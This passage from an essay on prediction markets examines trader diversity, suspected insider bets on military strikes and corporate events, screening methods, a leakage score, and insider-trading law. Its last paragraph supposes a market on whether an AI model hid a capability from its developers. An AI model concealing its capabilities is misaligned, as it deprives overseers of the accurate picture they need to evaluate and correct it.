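Neither method involves asking traders about their qualifications, beliefs or sources. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that a market operator, unlike an asker who uses full pivoting, doesn't need to know how information is distributed among the members. Traders who think the price is wrong decide for themselves how much to bet.

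A market can draw out what a few informed traders know only if they can bet enough to move prices. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examined Kalshi's markets on the 2024 US election, where 86% of traders were male and half were under 30. Where traders lived was related to which side they bet on, but the relationship was weaker among more active traders and disappeared among those with more than 100 trades. These active traders accounted for most of the volume and price movement, so prices did not reflect the political preferences of the traders as a whole.

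In 2016, traders on PredictIt, an older exchange, could each put no more than $850 into a contract. Positions there followed the traders' registered party more closely. If partisan traders had together bet $1 million too much on their candidate, twenty well-informed traders could have bet only $17,000 against them.

The Kalshi study attributes most of the volume to active traders, while Gómez-Cram and colleagues attribute most of it to traders who do not improve accuracy. Both can be true, because people who trade often are not necessarily skilled.

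Large bets are no better as a sign of information. Klement's *A fundamental flaw of prediction markets* describes a study by Daleep and colleagues (2026) of 5,456 markets on Polymarket and Kalshi. In 15-minute markets on cryptocurrency prices, the smallest traders had the highest average profit per trade and the largest traders the lowest. The largest traders also lost money on average in markets on basketball games and on the words a company would mention.

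Klement concludes from these results that market forecasts are worse than an unweighted average of opinions, but that doesn't follow. A large trader who loses money may have moved the price in the wrong direction, but other traders profit by moving it back, and nobody in these markets gave an opinion that could be averaged for comparison. The study also covers only three kinds of market, and trades on a 15-minute price movement may have little in common with trades on an election.

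If a small group supplies most of the useful information, an asker could also pick out good forecasters and consult only them. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers, 2024) compared LMSR markets with prediction polls, in which forecasters state probabilities directly and work in teams. Each system used either a small group of elite forecasters, chosen for their earlier accuracy, or a larger group of less accomplished ones. The small elite groups were more accurate in both systems, and accuracy did not differ significantly between markets and polls. The two systems were also equally good at identifying the elite forecasters.

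In an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, LMSR markets were more accurate than continuous double auctions, in which traders accept each other's offers.

These results suggest that an asker who can score people over many questions doesn't need a market to find the good forecasters. But a track record measures general judgment, so it wouldn't pick out a soldier who knows the date of one raid.

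### Suspected insiders

An insider has private information because of a job or a relationship, and usually has a duty to keep it confidential. In April 2026, the CFTC brought an enforcement action against an active-duty US soldier, alleging that he used classified intelligence to place bets on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. ForkLog identifies the soldier as Gannon Van Dyke and reports that the Justice Department has also charged him.

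Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes a case in which Israeli prosecutors charged two people in February 2026 over bets made during the June 2025 war with Iran, allegedly using secret military information. One of the accounts, "ricosuave666", bet seven times, including on whether Israel would attack on a particular day.

In other episodes, the suspicion of insider trading rests on the pattern of the trades. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that six new accounts bought contracts on a US–Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, some for as little as ten cents. The strike came hours later, and the accounts made about $1.2 million. The paper also lists Taylor Swift's engagement and several recent OpenAI product launches as suspected episodes. The trades on OpenAI's launches may not have come from its employees, because business partners might also know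 a launch date in advance and outsiders could guess it from public signs.

Dubach's longest case is an account that bet on Google's yearly search rankings. It was right on 22 of 23 bets and turned $3 million into $4.15 million in less than a day. Dubach calls the owner a suspected Google insider. The bets concerned related results from the same company, so luck is harder to rule out than it would be with 23 independent bets. One leaked list could have informed all of them, and so could one good analysis of public search data. The record is strong evidence that the trader had a good source, but little evidence about whether the source was confidential.

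### Screening for insiders

Researchers have tried several ways to find insiders among thousands of accounts.

| Method | What it examines | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Cram and colleagues | Polymarket accounts, 2023–2025 | 1,950 accounts that may have used non-public information |
| Mitts and Ofir | Each account's trades in each market | 210,718 unusual combinations of account and market |
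| Anti-Corruption Data Collective | 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes | 152 suspicious accounts in military markets |
| Nechepurenko | Price changes before the news | Scores for 88 of 12,708 markets, 12 of them reliable |

The 1,950 flagged accounts are about 0.1% of all accounts in the study. Even if they all belonged to insiders and were all in the skilled group, more than 96% of the skilled accounts would be unflagged. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts in detail and also think insider trading is unlikely to explain the performance of the largest winners. *Big Players ravage prediction markets* (Koppl, 2026) contrasts promoters' claims about these markets with the idea that insiders have the upper hand. The evidence so far suggests that insiders matter in certain markets, but not that they produce most of the accuracy.

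Mitts and Ofir scored each combination of account and market on five features:

- how large the bet was compared with other traders' bets
- how large it was for that trader
- how profitable it was
- how close it came to the event
- how strongly the trader favoured one side

The flagged trades earned about $143 million, or roughly $680 per account-market pair. They won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above the rate expected by chance.

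That number rules out luck for the group as a whole, but it doesn't distinguish insiders from skilled traders, because a group of careful analysts would also beat chance. With over 210,000 independent results, a success rate only about seven points above chance would be 60 standard deviations away from it. Profitability is also one of the screen's five features, so a high success rate is partly a result of how the screen chose its cases.

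The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) found that in markets on major military events, a class of accounts it calls Orcas consistently bet before large traders and bots did. Orcas had the highest returns on their bets, but the large traders and bots took most of the total profit. The Collective suggests that these later traders are watching the blockchain for bets that look like an insider's and copying them.

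Copying gets an insider's information into the price faster, but a hundred copied bets still rest on one piece of evidence. If the first trader was only guessing, the copiers will have moved the price for no good reason.

### The information leakage score

Nechepurenko proposes a score for markets instead of accounts. It measures how much of a market's total price change happened before the public could know the answer:

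(price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

Suppose a contract opens at 20 cents, trades at 60 cents just before the news and pays $1. The score is 40/80, or 50%, because half of the move came before the news. An insider could have caused that early move, but so could people who forecast well from public evidence.

The documented cases showed that the score can also be negative when an insider moves the price in the right direction. Most involved questions of the form "Will this happen by the end of April?", and the price of such a contract falls as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. Suppose it opens at 40 cents and, without the insider, would have fallen to 20 by the day of the event. The insider's purchases raise it to 30, and the event then happens. The score is −10/60, or about −17%. Nechepurenko's corrected version compares the price with the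 20 cents expected by that day, and gives about +17%.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, then tried to apply the score to 12,708 Polymarket markets on military, regulatory and corporate events, but could calculate it for only 88. For 76 of those, the score changed too much when the assumed time of the news was moved slightly, which left 12.

Nechepurenko used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with web search to find out when each event became public. A second check of 50 markets agreed on the exact date 57.8% of the time, below the target of 90%. Agreement was lowest for formal regulatory decisions, which often happen in stages and so have no single date.

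The score did no better on the known episodes. Nechepurenko collected 32 markets from eight publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading. Only one market could be scored, on US approval of funds that hold Bitcoin. Its score was about 1%, which gives no sign of a leak. Another 14 were worded too vaguely to date the event, since it is unclear, for instance, exactly when a military action becomes a "strike" or when someone is in "custody".

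Nechepurenko interprets these results as showing the method's limits and recommends combining it with evidence about individual accounts. The score is not yet a usable detector, and it has not been properly tested, because the eight episodes are only suspected cases. Nechepurenko estimates that a researcher would need about 14 confirmed cases to distinguish a detector that catches 70% of insiders from one with no ability.

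### Why good analysts look like insiders

Suppose two people buy contracts on a military strike for ten cents each the day before it happens. One works for the defence ministry. The other has noticed unusual flights of refuelling aircraft on a public tracking website. Both open new accounts, bet more than they can comfortably afford to lose and make the same profit. A test that uses only their trades can't distinguish the insider from the skilled trader.

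Because insiders are rare, even a good screen would flag many innocent people. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to an insider, and a screen catches 70% of insiders while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among 1.72 million accounts, it would flag about 1,200 insiders and 17,200 others, so only 6.5% of the flagged accounts would belong to insiders. Nobody knows these rates for the screens researchers have used, because too few cases have been confirmed to measure them.

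Mitts and Ofir acknowledge in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that some of the patterns they found could be unlikely coincidences. A profitable bet could also be part of a larger strategy that lost money elsewhere, or a hedge against another loss. For example, an airline that expects to lose money if a war starts might reasonably buy contracts that pay out if it does. Mitts and Ofir still believe the patterns are unusual enough to deserve serious scrutiny.

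A trader's record on other subjects helps a little in telling insiders from skilled traders. A general forecaster should do well on many subjects, while an insider should do well only on matters close to a particular employer or source. But a specialist in Iranian politics with no inside information would also have a narrow record. To settle the question, an investigator needs to know who owns the account, what that person had access to and when, and whom they spoke to. Researchers with only blockchain data can suggest where to look, but courts and employers can compel people to answer.

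Insiders are harder to tell from skilled traders while a market is still open, because Mitts and Ofir's screen depends on profits, which nobody knows until the outcome is settled. To stop an insider before then, an exchange would have to act on weaker evidence, and it might block traders whose research is making its prices more accurate.

### Whether insiders should be allowed to trade

Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has argued that whether insiders should trade depends on what a market is for. The WinePress quotes his example of an admiral on a ship in the Suez Canal. If most people use the market to learn whether the canal will reopen, they benefit when the admiral trades, because the price then includes what he knows. Armstrong added that people who care about the market's integrity may not want the admiral to trade, and he did not consider the question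 clear-cut.

The argument is strongest when the information would otherwise stay hidden for a long time and the public could use it. It is weaker when someone buys hours before a strike, since everyone will soon know about the strike anyway. Such trades make the final price look very accurate but give the public little time to act on the information.

Insiders can also discourage other informed traders. Dubach argues that market makers who fear insiders widen the gap between their buying and selling prices. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents on public information, one order in ten comes from an insider who knows the outcome, and the rest are random. To avoid losing money, a market maker has to sell at 55 cents or more and buy at 45 or less. An analyst who does research and estimates the probability at 54% would then expect to lose money by buying, so the price never reflects that research.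 Whether insiders make prices more accurate overall depends on how much of this research they discourage.

The admiral's trade would also do harm outside the market. He would be breaking his duty to the navy, and the possibility of profit would give other officers a reason to leak. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective warns that if speculators can spot an insider's bets and react within minutes, foreign militaries and intelligence agencies can do the same. The target of an attack could learn of it from a sudden purchase of contracts. Polymarket's public records also help researchers and investigators find the trader afterwards, which the Collective calls the platform's redeeming feature.

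Existing law covers only some insider trading in prediction markets. Mitts and Ofir explain that US securities law has two main theories of insider trading. The classical theory rests on a corporate insider's duty to shareholders, which doesn't fit a bet on a military raid or a singer's engagement. Under the misappropriation theory, it is an offence to trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The CFTC's anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, takes a similar approach for the markets the CFTC oversees. A separate provision of US commodities law bars federal employees from trading on non-public information from their work.

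These rules depend on how a trader got the information, not on how much the trader knows. The analyst who watched public flight data has broken no duty, however large the profit. In February 2026, Dubach wrote that the CFTC had brought no insider-trading cases over prediction markets. The CFTC brought its first two months later, against the soldier, but that case concerns classified intelligence, where the duty of secrecy is unusually clear. Cases about product launches or search rankings would depend on employment contracts and company policies, which vary more.

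In a market on whether an AI model hid a capability, the best-informed traders might be the developer's own staff, most of whom will have signed confidentiality agreements. Trading may break those agreements and expose them to legal action, but if they stay out, the price won't reflect the most useful evidence. A sponsor who wants that evidence would do better to get the developer's permission to question the staff directly.
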